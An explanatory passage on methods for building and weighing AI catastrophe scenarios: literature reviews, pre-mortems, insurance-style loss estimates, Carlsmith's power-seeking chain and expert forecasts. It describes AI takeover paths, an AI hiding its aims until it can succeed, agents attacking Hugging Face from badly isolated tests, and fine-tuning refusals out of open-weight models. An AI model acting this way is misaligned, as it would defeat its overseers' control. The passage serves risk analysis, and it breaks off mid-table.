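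Organisers could fix some of this. They could give the warning signs to one junior player and see whether the news reaches the person in charge, or make each team get approval from a parliament or board before it acts. They could also run the same scenario many times and change only one thing, such as how far ahead the leader is.

Getting useful numbers would take a lot of games. Suppose the leading company pauses in 6 games out of 10. Even if the games are independent and the players behave exactly like real executives, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. In the worked example, with an 80% cut from year three whenever the company pauses and no cut otherwise, that range alone would put the five-year risk between about 10% and 22%.

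## Searching for rare events that the main storyline leaves out

In a role-play game, dice and opponents produce surprises, but an author who writes alone and always picks the most likely next step will leave out nearly all surprises. Suppose a scenario has 20 steps, and each has a 5% chance of a major surprise, such as a war, a financial crash or the theft of a leading AI model. At every step, the most likely outcome is no major surprise, so the author writes a scenario without any. The chance that all 20 steps pass without one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

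The surprise-free story may still be the most likely single story. A story with a surprise only at step 7, for example, has a probability of just 1.9% (0.05 × 0.95¹⁹). But the 20 stories with exactly one surprise have a combined probability of 38%, slightly more than the story with none. The author needs additional scenarios to cover these surprises, because adding a war to the main storyline would make that storyline even less likely.

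The 36% is also based on the assumption that surprises are independent. If instead half of all futures are calm, with no surprises, and half are turbulent, with a 10% chance of a surprise at every step, the average chance per step is still 5%, but the probability of a surprise-free path is 56%. An author who ignores surprises is then right more often, but the turbulent futures have two surprises each on average, so the author misses worse combinations, such as a financial crash in the middle of a war.

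### Reading what others have imagined

The easiest way to find missing events is to read what other people have written. According to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, researchers on the AIxrisks project checked 3,184 documents in 2026 and kept 58. Each of the 58 describes at least one complete path to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. The researchers found 95 scenarios in these documents and sorted them into eight families.

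| Group | Families |
|---|---|
| AI takes control of the future | One uncontrolled system; several independent systems; a coordinated group of systems; a gradual handover by people |
| A few people hold all the power | A totalitarian regime that relies on AI; extreme inequality after AI displaces workers |
| AI makes people more destructive | Dangerous inventions; automated warfare |

*Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, seems to describe this project. The organisers collected documents from academic databases and from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and asked experts to suggest anything missing. They wanted documents that explain how a catastrophe would happen, so they excluded any that only cite someone else's scenario or that assume one in order to discuss a remedy. They registered their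 rules for including documents in advance, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient document later.

The researchers wrote out a sequence of events for each family. These sequences are probably the most useful part for a scenario writer, who can check whether the main storyline rules out each one or just doesn't mention it. Experts can also dispute one step without having to accept or reject the whole scenario.

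RBC-Ukraine reports 60, 1 and 3 scenarios in the three groups, but these add up to 64 rather than 95. It also lists two families in the middle group but only one scenario. These counts must be incomplete or garbled, so they can't be used to compare the groups.

Even correct counts wouldn't be probabilities, as the researchers emphasise. A count rises whenever somebody publishes another scenario. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* describes control by malign AI agents as apparently the most discussed extinction scenario. People may discuss it most because it is the most likely, because it is frightening, or because early authors wrote about it and later ones replied.

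The number of scenarios also depends on how finely an analyst divides them. One scenario about automated warfare could be split into ten, each about a different pair of hostile countries, without making war any more likely. Scenarios can also overlap, as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* acknowledges about its own list. For example, a totalitarian regime might start an automated war and then lose control of its weapons, which would fit at least three of the eight families.

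A review's findings also depend on its research question. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) started with 1,781 documents, selected 86 papers and arrived at 13 categories of risk, including environmental harm and discrimination. It covered large-scale threats to societies and economies, whether or not people could recover from them. Any review also reflects what the literature tends to cover. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined the unstated assumptions behind writing on existential risk and describe a concern with AI as an autonomous agent that seeks power. Fewer people may have written about disasters that don't involve such an agent.

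Two teams can roughly estimate how many scenarios they have missed by making separate lists and comparing them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios, another lists 15, and five are on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's scenarios, so it has perhaps found a third of all scenarios, which would make the total 60. The two lists contain 30 different scenarios, so about 30 are still missing. This method works only if the teams are independent and every scenario is equally easy to think of. If the teams have read the same books, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

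### Working backwards from a disaster

A writer can also assume that the disaster has happened and work backward, asking what made it possible, then what made that possible, until the story reaches the present. The writer then marks the points where somebody could have prevented the disaster. This method predicts poorly, but it suits a search for missing events because the purpose of the search is to find a path to disaster.

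Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, a permanent loss of human influence, and catastrophes from which people recover. A writer who looks only for ways everyone could die will miss gradual disempowerment, as well as wars that could end civilisation for good while leaving a small group of survivors.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, start from the death of all or almost all humans and sort the ways it could happen by who, if anyone, intended it. This is useful because the categories can cover every case. Either some people wanted the outcome, an AI did, or nobody did. If the writer has no story for one of these, that category is a good place to look for missing events.

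The search can also start from a good ending. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen et al., 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people may ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals may not lead it to destroy humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. A hopeful storyline usually relies on one of these, and the writer can look for events that would make that one fail, such as an election that leads to the collapse of a ban.

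In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation worked backwards from human extinction. They hypothesised that AI could not kill everyone, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if states make AI part of the decision to launch, or if an AI gains unauthorised access. In their pathogen scenario, people plan and carry out the attack with AI as a tool, creating new pathogens in a laboratory and releasing them in several places.

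Human adaptability makes the last part of an extinction scenario the hardest. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and some of them would probably find food and start again. The RAND researchers could not show that any of the three routes would certainly lead to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out. They thought an AI would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, get help from people or hide from them, and keep itself running once people were gone.

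These requirements are hard to meet, which is a reason to think extinction is much less likely than a catastrophe that kills a million people. But the argument from human adaptability is weaker when the threat can adapt too. Unlike a natural plague, an AI that wanted everyone dead could keep searching for survivors. The conclusion about nuclear weapons is also a structural assumption that holds only while governments keep AI out of their command systems.

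The Belfer Center's pre-mortem of October 2026 works backwards from a smaller disaster, a terrorist attack that uses AI. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the pre-mortem's thresholds (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) also appear in some laws on frontier AI. Businesses use pre-mortems on their own projects because people are often more willing to mention a weakness when they don't have to argue that failure is possible. The Belfer researchers wanted to help prevent such an attack or, if one happens, to prepare for a better-informed discussion of how to prevent another.

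Casper expects an attack of this kind to involve biological, chemical or cyber weapons. He thinks the attacker will probably use an open-weight model, or a closed model with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model can filter dangerous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitor conversations and users. Once a model is available to download, anyone can train the refusals away for a few thousand dollars at most. Casper says about 15,000 models altered this way are available on Hugging Face.

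Casper also says that an attack will happen eventually, and that the risk is credible within months or a year or two. The pre-mortem supports this forecast less well than it supports his findings about the route, because researchers who assume that an attack has happened can learn which weaknesses it would exploit, but not when it would happen. For the timing, he relies on a separate observation that harmful AI capabilities have tended to spread once they exist. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research on them and there has been no major incident so far.

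If the researchers had assumed an accident instead of terrorism, they would have arrived at different weaknesses, perhaps badly isolated tests like the ones from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Safeguards against malicious users would have mattered much less.

### Adding shocks from outside

Working backwards finds routes to a disaster that the writer already has in mind. To find others, the writer can take the finished storyline and disturb it:

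1. List events that the storyline doesn't produce by itself, such as a war over Taiwan, a pandemic, a financial crash, the theft of a leading model, or a discovery that makes AI training a hundred times cheaper.
2. Insert each event at an early, a middle and a late date, one at a time.
3. Write a paragraph on what each government and company would do next.
4. Write a full scenario for any event that changes the ending, or that makes a precaution stop working.
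5. Try those events in pairs.

Trying each of five shocks at three dates takes only 15 short sketches. The date can matter as much as the event. A war that cuts off the supply of Taiwanese chips would slow every American developer in 2027, but might have little effect in 2038 if other countries had built enough chip factories by then.

AI 2040 assumes that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's AI chips would need more than a decade to become decisive. If that project alone discovered how to train AI with a hundredth of the compute, its chips could do as much training as one and a half times the world's entire stock could before, and it would need only a small part of that decade. If everyone made the discovery, the secret project would gain no relative advantage, but it could still build a dangerous system much earlier than the plan allows for. The plan therefore needs some way to notice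 or control discoveries as well as chips.

Some shocks happen often enough to estimate a base rate. The world has had at least five pandemics since 1918: the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and Covid-19. At that rate, there is nearly a 50% chance of at least one in fourteen years, the length of AI 2040's storyline. A writer can still leave a pandemic out if a sketch of its consequences suggests it would only delay the story by a year, but not on the grounds that it is improbable.

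### Dark Speculation

These searches produce a list of disasters but don't establish how much weight each should get. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for getting from such a list to an estimate of losses. It divides catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that have been imagined but haven't happened, and those that people have observed. Writing scenarios can move a type of disaster from the first group to the second, so analysts can include it without waiting for it to happen.

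Their model for this is a regular exercise in which the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asks insurers what an invented attack would cost them. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and scatters radioactive caesium. The description specifies the amount of caesium, the wind speed and the districts downwind, up to about 10 kilometres away. Insurers estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical costs. The date had already passed, which presumably lets them use the policies they had at the time.

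Carpenter and colleagues want the same for AI. In their proposal, an agency writes a detailed catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters (people who estimate risks for insurers) judges how often it would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines their figures with estimates from real events and publishes the result. It keeps writing scenarios as long as the next one seems likely to be worth more than it costs. Carpenter and colleagues expect the early rounds to be worth the most, because people who don't write scenarios will gradually learn about some of the same dangers anyway.

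The calculation uses a *compound Poisson process*, a standard insurance model in which both the number of events and the size of each loss are random. The total loss by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

where *N*(*t*) is the number of events so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. Events arrive at a constant average rate λ, and an event today doesn't make another more or less likely tomorrow. If the average loss per event is *m*, the expected loss per year is λ × *m*.

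The estimator adds up λ × *m* for every observed and imagined type of event. Carpenter and colleagues compare it with an analyst who knows about the observed losses but notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. That analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) times the expected loss from imagined events. The figures in this example are invented.

| Type of event | Status | Events per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
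|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud and hacking | Observed | 2 | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| AI shuts down a national power grid | Imagined | 0.01 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| AI-designed pathogen | Imagined | 0.001 | $5 trillion | $5 billion |

The estimator gives $7 billion a year. An analyst who uses only observed losses gets $1 billion, and one who also includes a fifth of the imagined risk gets $2.2 billion, which is still $4.8 billion too low. Experience would probably not correct either analyst within ten years, because the two imagined events have a combined rate of 0.011 a year, which gives about a 90% chance that neither happens in that time.

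### Whether the assumptions hold

The comparison favours speculation partly because of how Carpenter and colleagues set it up. They measure the other analyst's error against their own estimator, but the error against the truth is what matters. They allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss figures but assume these mistakes average out to zero.

Suppose the underwriters overestimate the pathogen's frequency tenfold, and the true rate is 0.0001 a year. The true expected loss is then $2.5 billion. The estimator's total is $4.5 billion too high, while the total from the analyst who used only observed losses is $1.5 billion too low and therefore closer. If the other figures are right, adding an imagined event brings the total closer to the truth only when the estimate for that event is less than twice its true value. Underwriters could easily exceed that limit for something that has never happened.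 A regulator might still prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low, but that depends on how much the extra caution costs.

The Atlanta exercise can't show whether underwriters would do better, because insurers in it mainly estimate losses. They know which buildings they insure and what the buildings are worth, but they don't have to estimate how often such a bomb would explode. The chance of an explosion on that corner at that minute is practically zero, so an underwriter would have to estimate the rate for a whole class of attacks, perhaps radioactive bombs in large American cities. If the agency then wrote ten stories about such bombs and added up the estimates, it would count the same risk ten times. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that the events must not overlap, but the exercise doesn't show how to separate them.

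The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. A new hacking technique could lead to several attacks in a row, as the paper acknowledges. In the table, one grid attack a century costs $1 billion a year on average, and so would a burst of five attacks once every 500 years. But the burst would cause $500 billion in damage at once, and probably more, because engineers who could repair one grid might not have the spare parts for five.

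Carpenter and colleagues suggest that assuming a constant rate may be reasonable for an AI that hides its aims, since it would avoid revealing when it will act. But an event can be unpredictable without being equally likely every year. In Cotra's story, Alex learns to wait until it can succeed, so the rate would stay near zero for years and then jump. A long quiet period should therefore not reassure us, and an average rate over the whole period would be misleading.

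The full model includes a gradual trend, but the procedure is designed to estimate only sudden jumps, so it leaves out slow damage. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes catastrophes that build up through many smaller disruptions that each slightly weaken the economy or the political system, until society passes a critical threshold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) puts gradual disempowerment in the same class. An agency that asked only for sudden disasters would miss these scenarios, so it needs a second search for conditions that are slowly getting worse.

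The estimator leaves out events that nobody has imagined, because nobody can estimate them. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. The AI researcher Toby Walsh is less worried. In Homeland Security Newswire's *How Would AI Actually Kill All Humans?*, he ranks five routes to extinction and considers the one that people can't foresee the least probable. He may be right, but his ranking is hard to test, and how much probability to assign to unforeseen events depends on how thoroughly people have searched.

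A hostile AI could also read the published scenarios and choose a plan they don't cover. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though this would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them.

### Why writers and underwriters should be separate

Someone who has spent weeks writing a catastrophe scenario may come to believe in it, and a detailed story can seem more probable than it is. Suppose the agency describes a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, and a government intends to halt AI development if the expected loss exceeds $50 billion a year. If the disaster happens once in a thousand years on average, it adds $100 billion a year to the expected loss and triggers the halt. If an underwriter goes through the steps and concludes that once in 100,000 years is more realistic, it adds only $1 billion a year. Because the decision depends on the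 estimated frequency, someone other than the scenario's writer should make that estimate.

The writer may also have something to gain. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Los Angeles Times that AI companies find doomsday arguments tempting because they help them recruit. Underwriters can have interests too. An insurer that sells cover for AI accidents may profit from high estimates, and one that works for an AI developer may prefer low ones.

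Separating the two groups prevents only some errors. Carpenter and colleagues assume in part of their analysis that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster gets larger, but don't explain how. The opposite seems at least as plausible, because the largest disasters have the least data. Underwriters who lower the frequency whenever a story sounds extreme would also dismiss the rare story that deserved attention. And if both groups learned about AI from the same few authors, they may make the same mistakes however carefully the agency keeps them apart.

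The underwriters and writers will need some contact, since an underwriter may need to know whether a laboratory in the story has guards. A sensible rule would let underwriters ask for missing facts but keep the writers from suggesting a probability. Several underwriters could also submit separate estimates before discussing them, so the agency can see how far they disagree.

A scenario can be useful even if estimates of its probability differ by a factor of a hundred. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people. Each step depends on the one before, so a reader can look for the easiest step to prevent. The AI company could detect the request, and laboratories could monitor their stocks of the ingredients. Both measures would also work against an attack on an airport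 or a stadium, so a government can judge them without knowing how often anyone would choose the subway.

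## Assigning probabilities to scenarios and combining them

A government can ask laboratories to monitor their stocks of nerve-agent ingredients without knowing how likely an attack is. But it needs at least rough probabilities of both an attack and an AI takeover to decide how much to spend on preventing each. People tend to make two errors when they judge the probability of a scenario, and both usually raise their estimate.

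### Adding detail and splitting the future

Each detail in a scenario is another thing that has to happen, so adding details can't make the scenario more probable. Formally, the probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability that A happens. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this the *conjunction rule* and argues that people break it because a more detailed scenario can look more typical of what they expect.

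In one experiment described in *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, people bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. They chose one of three sequences, RGRRR, GRGRRR or GRRRRR, and would win $25 if it came up on successive rolls. GRGRRR contains more green than the others, so it looks more like what the die would produce, and 65% of people chose it. But it is RGRRR with a G in front, so it can't come up unless RGRRR comes up too. The probability of rolling RGRRR in five rolls is 0.82%, while the probability of rolling GRGRRR in six is 0.55%.

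Professional forecasters make the same mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that break *and* a Soviet invasion of Poland. The typical estimate for both events together was about 0.5%, more than three times the estimate for the break alone.

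The analysts' answers are partly defensible, because nobody saw both questions and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group hadn't thought of. So a detailed scenario can be a good reason to raise the probability of the general outcome. For example, someone who reads about AI-designed pathogens for the first time may reasonably come to think AI catastrophe more likely, but they can't reasonably think the pathogen scenario is more likely than AI catastrophe in general.

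Asking forecasters to think in frequencies may help. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people do this, and Collins examines his claim with some sympathy in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. A forecaster could imagine 1,000 futures and count how many contain an AI catastrophe, then how many of those involve a pathogen. The second count obviously can't be larger than the first. The forecaster can't use this method to determine the first count, though, because nobody can observe 1,000 futures.

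Splitting the future into many stories causes the other error, which is to give them too much probability in total. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had people judge possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec. After they worked through specific ways each future could come about, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were especially prone to this, apparently because they could see how almost any story might come true.

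Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler measured a similar effect in 1994 with a simpler question. They asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%.

A writer with eight AI scenarios can easily give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%. If each gets 20%, the total is 160%. Dividing every figure by 1.6 fixes the total, but it assumes that the writer overestimated every scenario by the same factor and that no ninth scenario exists. It is probably better to start with a broad estimate, such as the probability of any catastrophe, and divide it among the scenarios, leaving some for catastrophes that nobody has described.

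### Carlsmith's six premises

One way to avoid being persuaded by a story as a whole is to break it into steps and judge each separately. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote the argument as six premises and judged how likely each was if all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

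| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a power-seeking version that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
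| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers not to rely heavily on his numbers. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that put the risk above 10% but gave no new figures for the premises.

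A reader can update part of the chain without redoing the rest. Someone who is now certain that people can build such systems and have strong incentives to do so would raise both the 65% and the 80% to 100%. If the other four numbers stay the same, the product is 9.9%, close to Carlsmith's revised figure, though he may have had different reasons for his revision.

The chain already allows for people's responses to danger, mostly in the premises about trillion-dollar damage and total disempowerment. Carlsmith expected many smaller failures before the first trillion-dollar one, so damage could reach that level only if people had not responded adequately to the earlier failures. Even after a trillion dollars of damage, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas, he thought people might still prevent total disempowerment. If nothing could stop a power-seeking system after its deployment,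 both premises would be certain, and the estimate would rise from 5% to about 20% (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95). People's responses account for only part of that difference, because some of the systems might be too limited to do that much damage.

Carlsmith gave examples of people limiting risky activities and of people failing to. Countries such as the United States built fewer nuclear reactors after accidents, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning. But a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and emissions were still a growing problem when Carlsmith wrote. He thought that at some point nearly every cautious developer might know that certain AI systems were prone to seek power, and that less cautious developers would use those systems anyway.

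His figure covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power. It leaves out a dictator who uses an obedient AI to stay in office forever, for example, so it isn't an estimate of the total risk from AI.

### Whether long chains understate the risk

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low, and blamed part of the difference on the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that a forecaster who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step something like 50%. The answer then depends mainly on the number of steps. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's appendix has a three-step version of his argument, but its probabilities also multiply to about 5% because he chose them to be consistent with the original.

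Soares's own estimates show how hard this effect is to avoid. He gave the three steps in the shorter version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He gave the six steps in the longer version 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He had expected the longer chain to produce a lower answer, and said his real estimate was higher than either.

Soares's explanation is that the steps share causes. If governments are bad at dealing with AI, both early and later failures become more likely. Someone who imagines that an early failure has happened should therefore become more pessimistic about governments and raise the probabilities of later failures. Soares suspects that people don't raise them enough.

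An invented example illustrates the size of this error. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. In a careless world, there is a 90% chance of trillion-dollar damage and, if that happens, a 65% chance that it grows into total disempowerment. In a careful world, these chances are 40% and 15%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and multiplying them gives 26%. But the true chance of both is 32% (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.15), because most of the worlds with trillion-dollar damage are careless ones. The probability of disempowerment given trillion-dollar damage is therefore about 50%, not 40%, and the whole chain gives 6.4% instead of 5.1%.

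This is a fairly small correction. A forecaster who had properly imagined the earlier damage would have said 50%, so the error is in that estimate, not in the multiplication. For the overall figure to rise from 5% to anywhere near 77%, the shared cause would have to affect nearly every step, or the forecasters would have to disagree about the steps themselves, as Soares and Carlsmith did. Soares expected society to waste any warning and thought an AI capable of a trillion dollars of damage would probably be capable of killing everyone. Carlsmith found the second point plausible and considered revising his figure for disempowerment.

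The other part of the objection is that a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, a laboratory might build a power-seeking system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith agreed that his product was a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. He did not think the routes to catastrophe he had missed made up close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he was right, including them would less than double his estimate.

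Carlsmith also defended long chains of steps for arguments that require many things to go wrong. For example, nobody would call it biased to multiply the probabilities in a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. In his view, forecasters have to identify the steps an argument needs and treat any cause that several steps share as a separate step. He thought the argument for AI catastrophe needed at least three separate claims: that powerful AI arrives, that aligning it is hard, and that people fail to align it.

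Soares suggested testing the method by writing *survival* as a chain of conditions that must all hold. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without one of the three, so this chain leaves out ways to survive, just as his own leaves out ways for disaster to happen. If a forecaster's two chains give 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival, at least one of them is badly wrong, because the two should add up to 100%, and the forecaster has to recheck the steps.

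Eli Lifland makes a related objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks the chain leads people to ask how humanity avoids a catastrophe, when they should ask how it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that reaches 2070 unharmed passes Carlsmith's test, even if it is still unsafe because nobody fully controls its increasingly powerful AI systems.

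The same argument came up again over the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He multiplied a 90% chance that people build superintelligence, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can defeat humanity. Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, objected that the blogger had based each estimate on general uncertainty instead of imagining the world in which the earlier safeguards had failed. If ordinary training and better methods have both failed, for example, the problem is probably harder than people had thought.

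Bentham's Bulldog anticipated this objection in his original review. He wrote that he was conditioning each step on the failure of the earlier ones, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. Harms thinks that saying so isn't enough to avoid the error. Harms gives an example to show that general uncertainty can also raise an estimate. Someone who assumes a 1% risk from AI in each of the next 100 years, simply because 1% sounds reasonable for a year so far away, gets 63% over the century from almost no information. Harms also notes that Bentham's Bulldog gave 8% to misuse of AI, so the 2.6% that got the attention was the smaller of his two risks.

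TFD argues in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that someone who lists many ways for a thing to happen, and slightly overestimates the probability of each, will greatly overestimate the probability that it happens at all. Ten independent routes at 5% each give about a 40% chance of at least one. If the true figure for each is 1%, the chance is under 10%. Anyone who argues that disaster is likely because there are many paths to it may be relying on this kind of calculation without writing it out.

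A *fault tree* allows for both several steps and several routes. Engineers use these diagrams for nuclear power stations. An AND gate marks things that must all happen, and an OR gate marks alternatives. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. Near the top, an AND gate joins six conditions:

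- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- Somebody builds the AI that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought proper estimates would require a lot more research. The tree diagram can still be useful without them. For example, a reader can look for pairs of safeguards that fail for the same reason and so provide less protection than they seem to. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, complain that published estimates of AI risk often ignore these dependencies. They want researchers to build the scenario and estimate its probability as a single task, so that the probabilities reflect the causes in the scenario.

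Even a well-built tree can't justify a figure as precise as 5.1%. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends wide bands, such as 1% to 10%, for events with no historical data. Carlsmith's estimate varied over the same range with his mood. A band is less useful to a government that has set its limit at 5%, but the government should probably know that the risk could be on either side of that limit.

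### What forecasters expect under slow and rapid progress

A forecaster can also skip the steps and estimate the risk directly for each of several scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in May and June 2026, in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

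The Institute had asked about a catastrophe of the same size in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but without specifying how fast AI would progress. The table compares the medians.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress (2026) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress (2026) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts (2022) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
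| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

Assuming rapid progress multiplies the LEAP experts' risk estimate by five in the long run and by more than twelve before 2030. But their estimate for 2100 under rapid progress is lower than the one the tournament's experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups contained different people and only 30 AI experts answered the tournament's question.

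To make people think hard, the tournament had its 169 forecasters work from June to October 2022, first alone and then in teams, and offered prizes for good written arguments. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who predicted others well tended to give lower risks. Hadshar and the Institute warn against reading too much into that. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

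The groups differed even more about extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median AI expert gave 3% by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked both groups to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Much of the disagreement therefore remains even when both groups assume the same technology.

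Forecasters also disagree about which catastrophes count as AI-related. Under rapid progress, the median LEAP expert gave a 15% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe this large from any cause, and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Some forecasters thought AI would become so entangled with everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others counted nuclear war and pandemics as mostly separate from AI. If a government used AI to plan a nuclear strike in 2060, the two groups might classify the strike differently.

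### Combining the scenarios

The *law of total probability* turns conditional forecasts into an overall one. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each scenario by the chance of catastrophe within it, and adds up the results:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow)

Suppose there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress. With the LEAP medians for 2100, the overall risk is 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%).

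| Date | From the rapid scenario | From the slow scenario | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.25 points | 0.06 points | 0.31% |
| By 2050 | 1.25 points | 0.75 points | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 4% |

The rapid scenario has only a quarter of the probability but contributes 2.5 of the 4 percentage points of risk by 2100. A government that planned only for the most likely scenario would ignore more than half of the risk. Someone who thinks rapid and slow progress are equally likely would estimate the total risk at 6% instead of 4%.

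The formula works only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Slow and rapid progress leave a gap, since AI in 2030 could be much more than an assistant but still worse than the best humans at many things. Suppose this middle case has a 40% chance and a 5% risk, rapid progress stays at 25%, and slow progress has the remaining 35%. The overall risk is then 5.2%.

The law can also expose inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a forecaster holds both of the superforecasters' median views on extinction, 0.225% overall and 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. To be consistent, the forecaster can give it at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by then, because a higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.225% even if the risk without it were zero. If the forecaster thinks the chance is 50%, one of the three numbers has to change.

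But there may be no such forecaster, because each median is taken across the whole group, and the person with the middle answer to one question may give one of the highest or lowest answers to another. The three invented forecasters below have median answers of 25%, 10% and 2%, the same inputs as in the 4% calculation.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
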